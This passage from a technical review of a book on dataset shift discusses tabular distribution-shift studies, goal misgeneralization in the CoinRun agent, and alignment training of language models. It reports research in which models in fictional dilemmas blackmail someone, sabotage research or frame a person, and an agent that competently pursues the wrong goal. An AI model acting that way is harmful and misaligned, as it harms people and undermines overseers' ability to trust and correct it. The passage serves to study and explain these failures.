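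They attribute this to relevant variables missing from the tables. The income dataset, for example, did not include English proficiency. When they added it, the performance loss from California to Puerto Rico fell from about ten points to about two. Adding it made no significant difference for South Dakota, where English proficiency presumably varies less.

This agrees with Corfield's argument that whether something is a covariate shift depends on what someone recorded. It also fits Storkey's guess that source component shift may be the most common kind, since an unrecorded variable whose distribution changes acts like one of his hidden sources. On this evidence, Part I of the book is a better guide to tabular data than Part III.

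Liu and colleagues also tested how much a few labels from the new environment could help. They first looked for the kinds of people for whom p(y|x) differed most between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted a model to each place, using the shared input distribution, then fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions. The largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Adding 250 labeled examples from this group to the training data helped more than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico.

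### Later evidence

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study, reached the same conclusion in its August 2025 revision. Across eight datasets and 45 methods, those designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. This is not an independent confirmation, because the expanded version covers 172 pairs of populations, only three more than before.

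*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts, one for each ordered pair of 51 regions in each of three tasks, but all three tasks come from the same census survey. It also warns that training data may provide little information about the new population when p(y|x) changes.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls simultaneous changes in p(x) and p(y|x) "more common than not" in medicine. A method designed for only one of these changes can't correct for both.

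The evidence from business records is less clear. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) has eight tasks, such as predicting payment terms. It classifies four as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture of covariate and concept shift. Accuracy rose most on the four mixed tasks, by between 7.6 and 63.4 points. But accuracy can rise under pure covariate shift if easy cases become more common, so these classifications are weak evidence about whether p(y|x) changed.

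Another experiment, in *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), seems to support the book's emphasis. Researchers trained classifiers on altered data and tested them on unaltered data. Changing the class shares reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, whereas adding noise to the inputs reduced it by about two points at a moderate level and caused severe failures at a higher one. The paper calls this noise "covariate shift", but by Storkey's definitions it is closer to domain shift, because it changes how a case appears. A blurred 3 may look the same as a blurred 8, which changes p(y|x) for that image. The result shows that noisy inputs can do more harm than unbalanced classes, but not how much harm a pure covariate shift would do.

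Liu and colleagues expect changes in p(y|x) to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label, but their own data come only from economics and transportation. Covariate shift therefore seems a poor default assumption for records about people and a more plausible one for recognizing objects in photographs.

### What the standard problem leaves out

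Some failures don't fit the standard problem. If someone gives a digit classifier a picture of a letter, every answer it can give is wrong. Storkey's correction for prior probability shift can't help, because the classifier has no output for letters.

The book's distances and weights also describe whole samples, so they are of little help with a single strange input. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease that no training patient had, and a model is wrong about every such patient, its average error rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. A hospital would still want a warning about each of those patients. Chapter 8 has a section on single-class support vector machines, which people use to find unusual inputs, but the chapter is about estimating weights.

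Most chapters also treat the features as given. In real tabular data, the set of available features can change, and *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues) still describes this as a largely neglected problem. Globerson and colleagues' chapter covers features that disappear but not new ones. Deep networks raise a different problem because they learn their own features from pixels or words. Two networks can fit the same training data using different features, and importance weights have little lasting effect on a network that fits every training label.

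For some shifts, no test sample exists in advance. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* makes substitute tests from the data at hand. One of its methods splits a dataset so that the two parts differ as much as possible in chosen summary statistics. This can reveal a fragile model, but only if the later shift resembles the artificial one. Of the book's methods, only the adversarial training in chapter 10 prepares for a shift without a sample from it, and the user must know that the shift will consist of missing features.

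### The agent that ignored the coin

A well-known case from AI safety involves several of these omissions. Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else in the game earns points.

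In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

Whether this is covariate shift by the book's definition depends on what counts as the input, x. Reinforcement learning has no labeled examples, so one has to choose what x and y are. If x is the whole level and y is the best next move, then y is the same function of x as before, because the reward still comes from the coin. Only the distribution of levels has changed, so this is covariate shift.

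But the agent sees only part of the level at a time, and its network has no memory. In training, whenever the coin was off the screen, it was further to the right, but in the test it may be behind the agent. The best move for the same screen can then be different, so p(y|x) has changed if x is the screen. As with the income data, leaving out a variable means that the shift is no longer a covariate shift. The definition also takes the distribution of inputs as given, whereas an agent's moves affect which screens it sees.

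Importance weights could not fix the agent's behavior, even with the whole level as the input x. No training level had a coin in the middle, so p_tr(x) is zero for levels that do, and their weights are undefined.

Using only the weights that do exist would not help either. The rules "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same moves on each training level i, and therefore to the same loss L_i. The weighted total Σ w_i L_i is then the same for both rules, whatever the weights are. Which of the two is learned depends only on the learner's own biases, such as a tendency to learn simpler patterns first. Corfield's example of green and grue emeralds and Ben-David's example of the hundredth digit illustrate the same difficulty.

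More than two rules fitted the training levels. The agent consists of an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. Neither part had learned to go to the coin, since the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor to go right.

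Changing the training data worked much better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Importance weights would then be defined, and for a coin in the middle they would be about 1/0.02 = 50. But the agent improved without them, because even a few such levels make "go to the end" a worse rule than "go to the coin".

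Training levels don't have to cover every position, either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repetition of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. The agent handled the test levels even though most had no counterpart in training and so had undefined weights. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a large region before the agent stopped relying on where the cheese usually was.

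Average scores can hide this kind of failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level. The researchers also saw the trained agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

The book's theory measures failure by expected loss, which is the same for an agent that flounders and one that competently does the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues separate the two by testing whether the agent's path is more probable if it was pursuing some goal or if it was following a fixed program with no goal. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that had memorized a route and got lost. The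 calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as they intend, because they can't list every situation the model will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes tests using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of refusing in very similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

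A set of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice worked as well as that larger set, although it was about one twenty-eighth the size and less like the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

In this case the quality of the answers mattered more than how close the training examples were to the test, though someone who had learned about shift from the weighting chapters might expect the closest examples to be the most useful. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step that rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. The users' questions came from the same process in both versions, so comparing training and test inputs could not have predicted the difference. The results come from the developer's own tests on older models, and Kutasov and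 colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not test.

Earlier training also affects what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. As in CoinRun, the examples alone did not determine what the models learned. OpenAI has found that rewarding beneficial traits in one domain can improve behavior in apparently unrelated ones. The book has no theory of when such transfer happens, although Corfield's question about what background knowledge makes a pattern projectable applies directly.

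### What still applies

The book's definitions remain useful because they state exactly what changes and what stays the same, so researchers who create artificial shift can be sure which kind they have produced. *TAFFY* (2026) describes a model that learns from many tables how to make predictions on a new one, and it generates artificial environments to prepare the model for shift. For covariate shift, it picks a random center μ and gives each row a weight of exp(−τ‖x − μ‖), where τ sets the strength of the shift, so rows near the center become more common. Because the weight depends only on x, p(y|x) stays the same, as in the rule for selection on x in Hein's chapter. For another kind of shift, it uses a separate center for each class and holds the class shares fixed.

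The limits on unlabeled data have not changed either. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a detector that warns users of similar tabular models about harmful shifts. In one test, the researchers swapped the class labels and left the inputs alone. Accuracy collapsed, but the detector did no better than it had with no shift. On one dataset it seemed to detect the shift, but only because the sampling procedure had slightly changed the inputs.

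Ben-David's bound correctly allows for the agent's failure in the coin game. We can simplify the game to one decision per level, whether to stop for the coin or run straight to the end, and assume that the test coins are never at the end. The rule "go to the coin" makes no errors in training or testing, so λ, the smallest combined error of any one rule, is zero. That rule and "go to the end" agree on every training level and disagree on every test level, so half the distance between the two sets of levels is 1. For the agent that runs to the end, the theorem limits the test error to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is its actual test error. Someone with a sample of unlabeled test levels could estimate that distance and know, before running the agent on them, that its perfect training record guaranteed nothing about its test error.
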